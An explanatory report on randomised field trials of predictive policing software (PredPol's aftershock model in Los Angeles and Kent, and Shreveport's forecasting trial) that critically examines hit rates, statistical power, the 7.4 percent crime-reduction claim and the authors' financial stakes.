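# What field experiments on predictive policing teach about evaluating deployed AI decision support

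## What are police forecasting tools, and what would it mean for one to work?

Police forecasting tools are computer programs that use records of past crime to estimate where crime will happen next, or who will be involved. Police forces use the estimates to decide where to send patrols or which people to watch or contact, a practice usually called predictive policing. The tools are an early example of an AI adviser, a system that recommends or ranks while a person decides what to do. Since 2011, police forces in Los Angeles, Kent (in England), Shreveport, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh have tried them in field experiments, so there is evidence on what happened once officers had the forecasts.

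### Places and people

A place-based forecast predicts which small areas are most likely to have a crime in a coming period. The best-known product is PredPol, and *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the method that its founders tested. The program divides a police division into 150-metre squares and gives each one a risk score with two parts. One part reflects how much crime the square had over the past year. The other jumps when a crime occurs there and then fades, because one burglary makes another in the same spot more likely for a while. For each 12-hour shift the program marks twenty squares, known as prediction boxes, and officers go to them when they have time between calls. "We rank areas according to risk," the mathematician George Mohler said in Santa Clara Magazine's *To catch a thief*, but he conceded that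 it is not always obvious why a particular quiet block gets flagged.

A person-based forecast predicts which people are most likely to commit a crime or be the victim of one. Sarah Brayne of the University of Texas at Austin gives much the same definition in the National Academies' workshop record, *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). Brayne's slides (National Academies, 2024) include Chicago's Strategic Subjects List as an example. That list ranked people by their risk of shooting someone or being shot.

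Forecasts about places and forecasts about people have different consequences when they are wrong. Youngsub Lee and colleagues, in *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), note that sending a patrol car to the wrong block has a diffuse and probably mild effect on any one resident, while a person-based forecast directs police to someone who has not committed the predicted crime. They also find more policing research on places than on people.

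### Who built and paid for the first tools

Much of the early push came from the US federal government. In November 2009 the Department of Justice sponsored a symposium on predictive policing in Los Angeles, through its research agency, the National Institute of Justice, and its Bureau of Justice Assistance. Walter Perry and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research institute, describe this history in *Predictive Policing* (2013), a guide for police departments that the National Institute of Justice funded. They credit William Bratton and the Los Angeles police with the original vision.

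The symposium's working definition of predictive policing covered any policing strategy that uses information and advanced analysis to prevent crime, which included much of what crime analysts were already doing. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Predictive Policing Symposiums*, Tom Casady, the police chief of Lincoln, Nebraska, questioned whether this was a new paradigm or just existing concepts coming together. If forecasting software is mostly familiar analysis done faster, an evaluation has to look for a fairly small difference.

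In 2009 seven agencies won federal planning grants: the police departments of Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles, New York, Shreveport and Washington, D.C., and the Maryland State Police. RAND gave them analytic support and took on the evaluation. In 2011 two of them won larger awards to carry out their plans. Chicago received $1.5 million for work on gang conflicts, and Shreveport, the smallest department in the group, received $516,474 to forecast what it called tactical crime, such as robbery, burglary and car theft.

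PredPol grew out of university research. According to UCLA's page *Professor Jeffrey Brantingham*, the anthropologist worked with mathematicians, a criminologist and the Los Angeles police on models of how crime clusters form and dissolve, with support from the National Science Foundation. The company says it was incorporated in 2012 in *PredPol celebrates seventh anniversary* (2019), a post from its own blog reprinted by Santa Cruz Tech Beat. Mohler and colleagues also report research funding from the US Army, Navy and Air Force. They disclose that Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol and that five of their paper's seven authors held stock in it, so some of the people who ran an early randomised trial of the method stood to gain from a good result.

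### From forecast to result

A forecast does not reduce crime by itself. Perry and Hollywood, two of the RAND authors, wrote in a trade press article that "there's no point in being predictive without the policing." For a tool to reduce crime, the forecast has to be accurate and reach officers, officers have to change what they do because of it, and crime has to fall in response. Each step can fail even if the others are sound.

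A forecast can be inaccurate because of its data. RAND gives the example of a burst of burglary reports between seven and eight in the morning. The burglaries may have happened then, or owners may have arrived at work and discovered break-ins from the night before. If the break-ins happened overnight, a program that treats the time of the report as the time of the crime would send patrols hours too late, however diligent the officers were.

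Even a perfect forecast has no effect if it never reaches the people who would act on it. One discussion group at the 2009 symposium observed that analysts gather information and make recommendations to administrators, but that those recommendations do not reach the officer on the street.

Officers may also receive the forecast and carry on as before, sometimes because they have no time to act on it. Researchers call the amount of patrol or other action that a force delivers in response to a forecast the dose, and doses vary widely. In one Philadelphia experiment, which did not use forecasting software, foot patrols by new recruits covered their areas 16 hours a day, five days a week. An older experiment in Minneapolis aimed for three hours a day. Mohler and colleagues report that police there struggled to manage even that, and think one to two hours is realistic for many forces.

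Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, described a case of this failure in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). Ratcliffe and colleagues had found that in the two weeks after a shooting in Philadelphia, another shooting within 400 feet was 33 percent more likely than expected. Police could have used this pattern, but the project did not prevent repeat shootings, which Ratcliffe attributed mainly to limited police resources. A forecast also changes nothing when it marks a corner that local officers have known about for years and would have visited anyway, though this failure is harder to see.

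Finally, officers can turn up at the right place and time without preventing any crime. The theory behind place-based forecasting, as RAND sets it out, fits crimes between strangers such as robbery, burglary and theft, where an offender weighs an opportunity against the risk of getting caught. It fits violence between partners or relatives much less well. A patrol car on the right block does little to prevent an assault in an upstairs flat. An offender who sees the car may also commit the crime at another place or time instead, which is called displacement.

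### Compared with what?

Crime rises and falls for many reasons, so a drop after a force adopts a tool means little without a comparison. Mohler and colleagues dismiss the purest comparison, with streets that have no police at all, as neither practical nor ethical. Nobody running a police force has to decide whether to have police at all, either. "The comparison point is not no policing," Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop. Police have always predicted where trouble will occur, even if that only meant a sergeant sending extra officers to a part of town with a bad reputation.

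Most forces already practise hot-spot policing, which means concentrating patrol on small areas where past crime has clustered, with or without forecasting software. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey of 176 US departments in which nearly nine in ten used it against violent crime, and a later survey of a representative sample in which 75 percent used it. For forces like these, the realistic alternative to forecasting software is a map drawn by their own analyst rather than a sergeant's hunch. A force that only answers emergency calls might gain much more from the software. But it could also start with a simple hot-spot map, and RAND points out that small agencies can get the tools for one free or at low cost.

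Hot-spot policing is hard to beat because it works. The evidence comes from randomised trials and quasi-experiments. In a randomised trial, chance decides which areas, days or people get the new treatment. In Shreveport's forecasting trial, for example, three police districts used the new method while three continued as before, according to The Journalist's Resource. A quasi-experiment estimates an effect without random assignment, by finding or building a comparison group. In Kansas City, researchers compared gun crime in a beat where police were seizing more guns with gun crime in beats under ordinary policing. The weakness of a quasi-experiment is that the two groups may have differed from the start in ways nobody measured.

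Braga and colleagues gathered 65 studies of both sorts, containing 78 separate tests. The comparison places received routine policing in every test, and 62 of the tests reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. Nearby streets were more likely to benefit than to receive displaced crime.

The size of the effect depends on how one measures it. Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, reanalysed 60 of the tests. The statistic that earlier reviews had used implied an average reduction of 8.1 percent. Braga and Weisburd argue that it suits crime counts badly, and replace it with a ratio:

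$$\frac{\text{treated places before} \times \text{control places after}}{\text{treated places after} \times \text{control places before}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no effect. The average was 1.161, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.092 to 1.235. The paper reports this as a 16 percent reduction, which is slightly too high. If crime at the control places holds steady at 100, a ratio of 1.161 puts the treated places at 86, a fall of 14 percent. The 32 randomised tests gave a smaller reported effect than the 28 quasi-experiments, 12 percent against 21 percent, and the randomised figure is safer to rely on. Two of the 60 tests come from the Philadelphia forecasting trial, so the average includes some policing guided by software, but two tests cannot change it much.

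The College of Policing's *Hot spots policing* (2018), a British evidence summary last updated in September 2026, also concludes that the approach reduces crime. It draws on a 2024 review of violent crime that found a 24 percent reduction overall. The reduction was 35 percent where police tried to change the conditions behind the crime (problem-oriented policing) and 16 percent where they used traditional methods such as patrol. The lower figure is more relevant to forecasting tools, which have mostly directed patrols. The summary also records that 21 of the 65 studies in the 2019 review had problems carrying out the plan, including staff shortages, resistant officers and patrols that strayed outside the target areas.

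### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether predictive policing works may be asking any of three questions, and an answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to another.

Researchers can test whether the software predicts better than an analyst's map without changing what officers do. In a silent test, they record the forecasts without showing them to officers, then compare hit rates. The hit rate is the share of crimes that fall inside the prediction boxes. (Some authors instead use the term for the share of predictions that were followed by a crime.) Marking the whole city would give a hit rate of 100 percent, so a fair comparison gives the software and the analyst the same number of boxes of the same size. Most of the research goes no further than this kind of test, if it gets that far. Of the 161 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 155 used only past data.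 The other six involved real operations, including a programme of vehicle stops aimed at road crashes.

To test whether patrol at the predicted places cuts crime, researchers compare boxes that get extra patrol with similar boxes that do not. Given the record of hot-spot policing, extra patrol should cut crime at the places picked by any reasonable forecast, including one that an analyst made by hand from last year's map. A positive result is therefore evidence that patrol works, but it provides very little evidence about the software.

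The hardest of the three questions to answer is whether adopting the software reduces crime compared with existing practice, which is what a police chief with a budget needs to know. It is hard because the effect can be small even when the software predicts better than the analyst and patrols prevent crime. Suppose a city would have 1,000 burglaries over a few months, with 50 in the boxes the analyst chooses and 75 in the boxes the software chooses. If patrols prevent 12 percent of the burglaries in the boxes they cover, they would prevent 6 in the analyst's boxes or 9 in the software's. Adopting the software would therefore prevent only 3 more burglaries out of 1,000. The gain would be larger if patrols also protected the surrounding streets, or if officers used the better forecasts to do something more effective than drive past.

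A trial of adoption should normally rest on an intention-to-treat comparison, which compares groups as they were assigned, whether or not they used the tool as planned. A district randomly assigned the software still counts as a software district if its commander ignores it. Including such districts dilutes any effect, but commanders who embrace a new tool probably differ from those who shelve it, so dropping these districts would undo the randomisation and mix the software's effect with differences between keen and reluctant commanders. The diluted effect is also relevant to a chief deciding whether to buy the software, since some of the chief's own commanders will ignore it.

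A trial also needs enough statistical power, which is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Chance alone commonly moves a count of 1,000 burglaries up or down by 30 or so, and real crime data usually vary more than that. So a trial in the invented city would have almost no power to detect a reduction of 3 burglaries. It could probably detect a reduction of 150, but a force that already patrols its hot spots has little reason to expect one that large from a better map.

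## Did the Los Angeles and Kent trials show that an algorithm cuts crime?

The trials gave good evidence that an algorithm predicted crime better than human analysts, but little evidence that using it in place of the analysts reduced crime. Mohler and colleagues ran the tests between November 2011 and April 2013, and their paper is best known for reporting a 7.4 percent reduction in crime. That figure compares patrolling the map boxes the algorithm chose with patrolling no boxes. It also depends on how much time officers spent in the boxes, which the researchers did not randomise.

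### The aftershock model

The algorithm comes from seismology. An earthquake makes further earthquakes nearby more likely for a while, and seismologists describe this with what they call an epidemic-type aftershock sequence model. Mohler and colleagues used the same mathematics for crime. In each 150-metre square, which they label $n$, the expected rate of crime at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_n^i)}$$

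The first term, $\mu_n$, is the background rate, based on the past year's crime. The sum adds to that rate for every earlier crime in the square, where $t_n^i$ is the time of crime $i$. The parameter $\theta$ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and $\omega$ controls how quickly the extra risk fades. In this version a crime raises the risk only in its own square, but related versions let the risk spread to neighbouring squares.

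Suppose, for illustration, that $\theta$ is 0.1 and $\omega$ is 0.1 per day. A burglary then adds 0.01 expected crimes per day to its square, and this extra risk halves about once a week. A quiet square with one crime a year has a background rate of about 0.003 per day, so a burglary raises its risk to about 0.013, more than four times as high. But a square with twelve crimes a year has a background rate of about 0.033 per day, so it still ranks well above the quiet square the morning after the burglary. With numbers like these, the same busy squares would stay on the map for months.

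Nobody can observe which crimes are aftershocks, so the program estimates this. It starts with a guess at the three quantities. For each crime, it then calculates the probability that each earlier crime in the square triggered it, and the probability that it is a background crime. It uses those probabilities to update the three values: $\theta$ becomes the share of all crimes that it attributes to earlier ones, $\omega$ becomes one divided by the average delay between a crime and its aftershock, and $\mu_n$ becomes the number of background crimes per day. It repeats these two steps until the values settle. This standard method is called expectation-maximisation.

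In the trials the software did this at four every morning, using the previous 365 days of crime reports, and then ranked the squares. The researchers sized the squares to match a city block in one Los Angeles division. They describe the choice of a year of data as subjective, though other hot-spot studies have used one or two years.

### How the tests worked

The Kent trial was a silent test, so patrols could not affect the score. For 58 days in early 2013, the algorithm and a police analyst each picked twenty map boxes for every 12-hour shift in two divisions, Maidstone and Sevenoaks.

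The Los Angeles field trial covered three police divisions: Foothill from November 2011 to April 2012, North Hollywood from March to September 2012, and Southwest from May 2012 to January 2013. Each day an analyst and the algorithm produced separate maps. After both were ready, a random number generator determined which one officers would receive for the next 24 hours. The researchers dropped days when the analyst was absent. This should not bias the comparison, because those days had only one map and so no random choice to make.

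The trial produced 510 division-days (one division on one day), 249 with the algorithm's map and 261 with the analyst's. In Southwest, the researchers also ran a silent test by scoring whichever map the officers had not received that day.

Patrol officers had instructions to "get in the box" when they had time and to use their own judgement once there. They pressed a key on the car's computer when they entered and left. Nobody told them or their commanders that there were two kinds of map, and the maps had the same format. This blinding matters because officers who knew that a computer had chosen the boxes might have patrolled them with more effort, or with less. The blinding may have been imperfect, since the algorithm's boxes hardly moved from day to day and the analyst's moved a lot, and an attentive officer could have noticed the difference without knowing the reason for it.

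### The algorithm's hit rate was higher

In all three silent tests, more crimes occurred inside the algorithm's boxes than inside the analyst's. The table also gives the hit rates for a map of the squares with the most crime in the previous seven days and for boxes placed at random.

| Division | Algorithm | Analyst | Seven-day map | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
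| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The counts behind these percentages are small. In Maidstone the algorithm predicted 60 of 615 crimes and the analyst predicted 42. In Sevenoaks the algorithm predicted 39 of 576 and the analyst predicted 23. In Southwest the algorithm predicted 46 of 986 crimes on the days when officers had the analyst's map, and the analyst predicted 20 of 933 on the other days. Mohler and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the algorithm's favour and so make significance easier to reach. With a two-tailed test, the Maidstone result would fall just short of the usual threshold. For Southwest, the paper gives a p-value of 0.0012 in the text and 0.0184 in a table, and the published counts reproduce the one in the text. Still, the algorithm did better in all three places, and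 the combined results would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good.

How impressive this is depends on how good the analysts were, and the silent tests had only two, one in Kent and one in Southwest. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day placing 80 boxes, mainly by looking at where known prolific offenders and their associates lived, worked and spent time. The Los Angeles analysts spent an hour and a half to two hours a day, mostly placing boxes on clusters of recent crimes, which the researchers call "box-on-the-dots". Picking twenty separate squares for every shift also seems to have been hard. Depending on the division, 8 to 19 percent of the analysts' boxes were in squares that had no crime at any point in the trial.

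*Proactive Policing* (2018), a review of the research by a National Academy of Sciences expert committee, raises a problem with using crime analysts as the baseline for an algorithm. Analysts' skill, software and data vary greatly between police forces, and their normal work rarely involves picking out squares a few hundred feet wide. The same algorithm could look much better or worse against a different analyst doing a more familiar task.

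Another fairly simple explanation for the algorithm's advantage is that it used crime data from further back. In Southwest, 97 percent of its boxes on a given day appeared again the next day, and 62 percent were still there after thirty days. For the analyst, the figures were 27 percent and 3 percent. So the algorithm mostly sent officers to the same chronic trouble spots, while the analyst sent them to where burglaries had happened in the past week. In Southwest, the analyst did slightly worse than the plain seven-day map, though the difference could be due to chance.

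This suggests an obvious comparison that the trial did not include, between the algorithm and a map that counts the past year's crimes in each square and marks the twenty squares with the most. Any analyst could make such a map with a spreadsheet. It is also nearly the same as the aftershock model with $\theta$ set to zero, so comparing it with the full model would show how much the aftershocks add. Mohler and colleagues tested the analysts only against maps of the previous three and seven days, but they cite other studies, including one by Mohler, in which statistical models beat standard hot-spot maps on past data.

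One outside test casts doubt on how much the aftershocks contribute. PredPol advertised its product as "More Than A Hotspot Tool". The sociologist Bilel Benbouzid asked David Marsan, the French seismologist whose method the founders had adapted, to test that claim, as he describes in *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation*. Marsan ran the method on public crime data from Chicago that PredPol's researchers had used in one of their publications. In the best version of the model, aftershocks accounted for only 1.7 percent of what it explained about later crimes. Marsan concluded that there were good reasons to doubt that such models could beat simple hot-spot maps. The result may not hold in Los Angeles, and aftershocks may matter more for some crimes than others. But it fits what happened in Southwest, where the boxes hardly moved.

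### Where the 7.4 percent comes from

To estimate the effect on crime, Mohler and colleagues did not compare days with the algorithm's map to days with the analyst's. They fitted a line relating the number of crimes in a division each day to the number of minutes that officers spent in the boxes that day:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu_j + \beta_k X_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the number of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles on day $i$ in division $j$, and $X_{ij}$ is the patrol time in the boxes, in minutes. The term $\mu_j$ is the number of crimes the line predicts for that division with no patrol in the boxes, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. This $\mu_j$ is not the background rate from the aftershock model. The slope $\beta_k$ is the change in the number of crimes per minute of patrol, estimated separately for the algorithm's map and the analyst's.

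On algorithm days, the slope was −9.78 crimes per 10,000 minutes, or about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol. Officers spent an average of 617 minutes a day in the algorithm's boxes, or about half an hour per box. By the paper's calculation, this amount of patrol meant 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, which is 7.4 percent of the 58.17 weekly crimes the line predicts with no patrol.

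So 7.4 percent is the estimated difference between average patrol and no patrol, not the gain from replacing an analyst's map with the algorithm. *Predictive Policing* (2024), a primer for mathematicians by Johnson, McKenzie and Wong, gives the matching figure for the analysts' boxes, a reduction of about 3.5 percent, also against no patrol. If both estimates were exactly right, switching from the analysts to the algorithm would cut crime by about 4 percent.

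The paper's estimate of the money saved has the same problem, because it too compares the algorithm with no patrol. It projects savings of $17.3 million a year if the whole Los Angeles force used the algorithm, counting costs to victims, police and courts. The corresponding figure for the analysts' maps is $8.2 million. For a police chief who already has analysts, the relevant figure is the difference, $9.1 million.

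A more serious weakness is that the researchers randomized whose map officers received, but not how long officers spent in the boxes. Officers went when they were free, and the researchers attribute the large day-to-day swings in patrol time to how much spare time officers had. They also observe that visit lengths follow the pattern expected if incoming calls kept cutting visits short. On a quiet day, officers get fewer calls and can spend longer in the boxes, and there may well be less crime too. Patrol time would then be higher on days with less crime, even if the patrols deterred nobody.

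The published slope implies that each extra crime in a day went with roughly 20 fewer minutes of patrol in the boxes. (This calculation is not in the paper. It uses the published standard deviation of daily patrol time, 430 minutes, and assumes that daily crime counts vary about as much as they would by chance.) If dealing with one more burglary or theft kept officers out of the boxes for 20 minutes, the slope could appear without any deterrence. Owners discover some thefts only later, which weakens this direct link. But crime and officers' spare time could also both vary with the day of the week and the season, as between a cold weekday in January and a Saturday in August. The regression gives each division its own average but does not adjust for either. In Foothill and Southwest, patrol time also rose over the course of the trial, so if crime was falling over the same months, the decline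 would appear in the regression as an effect of the patrols.

Mohler and colleagues assigned maps at random, which makes algorithm days comparable with analyst days. They argue that patrol time therefore did not depend on whose map was in use. This is broadly right, though officers spent somewhat longer in the algorithm's boxes than in the analyst's (617 minutes a day against 552, a gap that could be chance). They also argue that this let them measure the impact of different amounts of patrol, but that does not follow, because assigning maps at random does not make days with a lot of patrol comparable with days with little.

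The effect is also surprisingly large. In the Southwest silent test, the algorithm's boxes held 4.7 percent of the division's crime. The share dropped to 3.9 percent when officers patrolled them, as expected if patrols prevent crime. But even if the patrols had prevented every crime in the boxes, crime in the division would have fallen by less than 5 percent. To cut crime by 7.4 percent, patrols would also have had to prevent a good deal of crime outside the boxes. This is possible, since hot-spot studies often find that nearby streets benefit, and the researchers describe how an offender who sees a patrol car may stop offending for some hours. It would still be a very large effect for half an hour of patrol per box per day, and the quiet-day explanation does not depend on it.

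### What the random assignment shows

The randomized comparison is simpler. It compares the average number of crimes on days assigned the algorithm's map with the average on days assigned the analyst's, regardless of how long officers spent in the boxes (an intention-to-treat comparison). Mohler and colleagues do not report this comparison, so the calculations below are this report's own, based on the numbers in their tables.

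| Division | Crimes per day, algorithm's map | Crimes per day, analyst's map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 346 / 62 = 5.58 | 347 / 62 = 5.60 | −0.3% |
| North Hollywood | 611 / 70 = 8.73 | 732 / 82 = 8.93 | −2.2% |
| Southwest | 981 / 117 = 8.38 | 986 / 117 = 8.43 | −0.5% |

The count of 986 crimes on analyst days comes from the paper's silent-test table, which covers the same 117 days using the algorithm's boxes. The table of hit rates under patrol undercounts crime on those days because it leaves out some Southwest shifts when the analyst drew fewer than twenty boxes. Both tables count only shifts with exactly twenty boxes, so a few crimes could be missing elsewhere too, and a proper analysis would start from the daily records.

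Across the three divisions, after adjusting for their different numbers of days, crime was about 1 percent lower with the algorithm's map. Chance alone could move that figure by roughly 6 percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with anything from a 7 percent reduction to a 5 percent increase. The real margin is probably a little wider, because crime counts usually vary more than they would by chance alone.

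This result is consistent with a true advantage of 4 percent, the gap that the paper's two slopes imply, so it does not show that the algorithm failed. The trial was too small to detect an advantage of that size reliably. Its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect it had an 80 percent chance of detecting, was about 9 percent. The researchers would have needed more than four times as many days to have the same chance of detecting a 4 percent difference.

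Even 4 percent may be optimistic. Suppose patrols prevent 12 percent of the crime in the boxes they cover, the average in Braga and Weisburd's randomised tests. The algorithm's boxes in Southwest held 2.6 percentage points more of the division's crime than the analyst's did, so switching from the analyst's map to the algorithm's would prevent about 0.3 percent of the division's crime. Benefits to the surrounding streets could raise that somewhat, but the effect would still be far too small for a trial of this size to detect.

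A second calculation uses the paper's own slopes. The abstract contrasts a significant effect for the algorithm's patrols with no significant effect for the analysts', which makes it sound as though the algorithm won. But one result can pass the threshold and another miss it without any clear difference between them. What matters is whether the two slopes differ from each other:

| | Slope (crimes per 10,000 minutes) | Standard error |
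|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's map | −9.78 | 4.27 |
| Analyst's map | −4.66 | 5.13 |
| Difference | −5.12 | 6.67 |

The difference is about 0.8 standard errors from zero. If the two maps were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than 40 percent of the time. This comparison is in one way fairer than the 7.4 percent figure, because quiet days should distort both slopes by about the same amount, so most of the distortion should cancel out of the difference.

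Mohler and colleagues find it reassuring that the algorithm's slope is 2.1 times the analyst's, since the algorithm also predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime. But the imprecision of the slopes weakens this evidence. Their standard errors are so large that the ratio could easily have been one or five.

### The case for assigning days

The researchers had two good reasons to assign maps by day instead of by area. Most hot-spot trials pick a set of places at the start, give some of them extra patrol and leave the others alone, which does not work well when the places to patrol can change every shift. Even carefully matched areas also never have quite the same officers or crime problems. By switching maps from day to day within a division, the researchers compared the same officers working the same streets. Both maps got the same mix of policing styles, from officers who enforce minor offences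 to those who prefer to talk to residents. This design later let two of the researchers and another colleague compare arrests by ethnic group under the two maps.

Counting crime across the whole division also keeps researchers from mistaking displacement for success. If patrols only move burglaries from the boxes to nearby streets, a count limited to the boxes will show a drop in crime, while a count for the whole division will not. But the wider count is much noisier, because more than 90 percent of the crime in each Los Angeles division happened outside the boxes, and random variation in that crime can hide an effect inside them.

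The algorithm competed with working analysts during normal police operations. The researchers also argue that without a test under these real conditions, practitioners would never believe it could match a human expert, which is a fair point about the hit rates.

The main risk in assigning days is carry-over, where a patrol on one day affects crime on the next. A burglar who saw a police car on Monday, when officers had the algorithm's map, might stay away on Tuesday, when they had the analyst's. Mohler and colleagues assumed that each day was independent, citing evidence that the effect of a patrol lasts about two hours. They also point out that random assignment makes each kind of day equally likely to follow the other, so both are equally exposed to any carry-over.

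Even with equal exposure, if patrols still deter crime a day later, the analyst's days get some of the benefit of the algorithm's days, and the difference between them shrinks. This carry-over could hide a real advantage for the algorithm, but it would not create a false one. If the effect does fade within a few hours, carry-over hardly matters. The researchers suggest that later trials could leave buffer days between the two maps or switch maps every week, though they accept that such trials would have to run longer to be equally precise.

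### The authors' stake, and how others read the result

PredPol's patent is based on the same aftershock model. Every author of the paper had a disclosed connection to the company or to one of the police forces taking part. The company's two founders held stock in it, as did Martin Short, Andrea Bertozzi and George Tita. The other two authors were senior staff at the forces. Sean Malinowski was a commander and chief of staff in Los Angeles, and Mark Johnson was head of analysis in Kent.

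A financial interest could have had little effect on some parts of this trial, because a random number generator chose the maps and the police recorded the crimes. The researchers had more freedom in deciding which analysis to put first. The paper mentions no analysis plan fixed in advance, and its headline result compares the algorithm with no patrol, although the trial randomly assigned maps from the algorithm or an analyst. Researchers with no financial stake might have made the same choice, perhaps because they were interested in patrol time. The National Academy of Sciences committee noted that some developers had evaluated their own forecasting algorithms and later sold them, and said it could not rule out bias in the findings.

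The same committee misread the headline figure of 7.4 percent as a reduction compared with days when officers used the analysts' maps, which is an easy mistake to make from the abstract. It also took the identical look of the two sets of maps as a sign that the algorithm was not much more precise. But the researchers gave the maps the same format so that officers couldn't tell them apart, and in Southwest only about 9 percent of the boxes were in the same places. The committee's overall judgement does not depend on either error, because it found too few robust studies to draw any firm conclusion about whether crime-prediction software works.

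Other summaries have been more favorable. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy (CEBCP) at George Mason University has a database that rates policing studies for practitioners. Its entry *Micro Places* classes the trial as "Very Rigorous" and the intervention as "Effective". The entry describes the regression accurately, including its reliance on patrol time, but does not mention that officers' spare time determined how much they patrolled. The Inter-American Development Bank lists the trial on a website about what works in public safety. Its *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs.Crime Analysts* gives the 7.4 percent as the result of an impact evaluation, and a reader who sees that title would naturally take the figure as the algorithm's advantage over the analysts.

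Lee and colleagues also cite the trial as a favourable result in *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing*, but it is not among the six field studies in their review. This is probably because they excluded models built only on police crime records, such as the aftershock model.

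## What did the trials in Shreveport, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh find?

The Shreveport trial found no detectable difference in crime between patrols guided by forecasts and those guided by ordinary hot-spot maps. In Philadelphia, property crime was 31 percent lower where a marked police car patrolled the predicted blocks, but there were so few crimes that chance could explain the gap. In Pittsburgh, serious violent crime was 25 percent lower at predicted hot spots that got extra patrol. Only the Shreveport trial compared forecasts with the maps police already used.

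### Shreveport: forecasts against ordinary hot-spot maps

Analysts at the police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own forecasting model, and RAND evaluated the trial in which officers used it in 2012. The model was a logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event. For each square of 400 by 400 feet, it estimated the probability $p$ of at least one property crime in the coming month:

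$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_7x_7)}}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_7$ are seven facts about the square, and the $b$ values are weights the analysts fitted to past data. Three of the inputs were counts of property crime in the past 14 days, in the past six months, and in the same month a year earlier. Another three were six-month counts of vandalism, disorder calls and juvenile arrests. The remaining input was whether people on probation or parole lived in the square.

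The analysts coloured a square orange if its predicted probability of a crime was 40 to 60 percent and red if it was higher. When they checked the model against the second half of 2011, only about a quarter of the red squares had a crime in a given month, less than half the share the model had predicted. The ranking of squares could still help to direct patrols.

The trial ran from June 4 to December 21 in six of the city's 13 districts. The department put four high-crime districts in one group and two with moderate crime in another, then randomly chose half of each group to receive the forecasts. The other three served as controls and kept using maps of recent crimes. Both the forecast and control districts ran special operations, in which officers worked overtime to patrol the places marked by the forecasts or maps and question people there. A federal grant paid for these operations in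 the forecast districts, while a city budget paid for them in the control districts. Only the control districts could also call in a citywide response unit.

RAND compared property crime during the trial with the same months of 2011. Crimes per district fell from 357 to 318 in the forecast districts and from 324 to 300 in the control districts. The drop was 16 crimes per district larger in the forecast districts, a difference well within what chance could produce (standard error 54). RAND found no statistical evidence that the forecasts reduced crime, but with only three districts on each side, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

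### How Shreveport's plan broke down

The analysts delivered the forecasts as planned, but commanders never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on what officers should do in the coloured squares. The analysts had no authority to tell commanders how to use the maps. As a result, the forecast districts ran two different programmes.

One commander ran two of the forecast districts, which RAND calls A and B. Officers there worked in two-person cars and did not answer routine calls. They stopped people for minor offences, such as walking in the road where there was a sidewalk, arrested those with warrants or serious records, and asked the rest what they knew about local property crime. The commander of District C, the third forecast district, focused on truancy and drugs. Officers there drove alone and also answered calls, and any officer could volunteer for the work.

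The districts also delivered much less of the intervention as the trial went on. Officers' overtime on the programme fell by more than 60 percent, from 1,149 hours in June to 351 in December, with most of the drop between August and September. In Districts A and B, the reasons were holidays, illness and injuries. In District C, officers preferred other overtime work, and too few of the available cars had air conditioning in the summer. Nobody gave RAND the programme's success as a reason for cutting hours.

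RAND then looked for patterns by month and district. This analysis was exploratory, because commanders' strategies and officers' hours were not randomly assigned. The table shows the change in property crime per district from the same month of 2011, minus the change in the matched control districts. A negative number means property crime fell more, or rose less, in the forecast districts than in the control districts.

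| Month (2012) | Officer hours, A and B | Relative change in crime, A and B | Officer hours, C | Relative change in crime, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 906 | −18.5 | 243 | +18 |
| July | 886 | −26.5 | 430 | +29 |
| August | 883 | −21.5 | 261 | −1 |
| September | 364 | −27.0 | 46 | −12 |
| October | 367 | −11.0 | 51 | +14 |
| November | 394 | +20.0 | 52 | +12 |
| December | 263 | +30.5 | 88 | 0 |

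Over the first four months, Districts A and B had about 23 fewer crimes per district per month than their controls, which RAND estimates as a 35 percent reduction. The result remains significant after a correction for the 18 tests RAND ran. But RAND chose the four-month window partly by looking at how hours and crime moved together during the trial. Crime in the forecast and control districts had also diverged by this much several times in the previous five years, when there was no programme.

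The timing of the changes in crime also does not match the patrol hours very well. The hours had already dropped by September, the month when Districts A and B did best against their controls. RAND suggests that earlier patrols may have had a delayed effect, or that the pattern was chance. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2018), a summary by the trial's funder, the National Institute of Justice, instead places the decline in effort in the last three months, when crime rose again.

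The reversal in November and December, when the forecast districts looked worse, may also be due to a large increase in special operations in the control districts. The control districts added these operations because they expected thieves to steal Christmas presents, and paid for them from the city budget that the forecast districts could not use.

The two kinds of map may also have sent officers to much the same places. The model's hot spots changed so little that the analysts soon stopped running it more than once a month, although they had chosen it over a rival partly because it picked out some blocks that police had overlooked. On ride-alongs in Districts A and B, RAND's researchers heard officers looking at a new map say that they already knew where the hot spots were. District C's commander thought that a forecast covering a month could lead only to ordinary hot-spot patrols. RAND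 recommended that future trials measure how much the two kinds of map differ.

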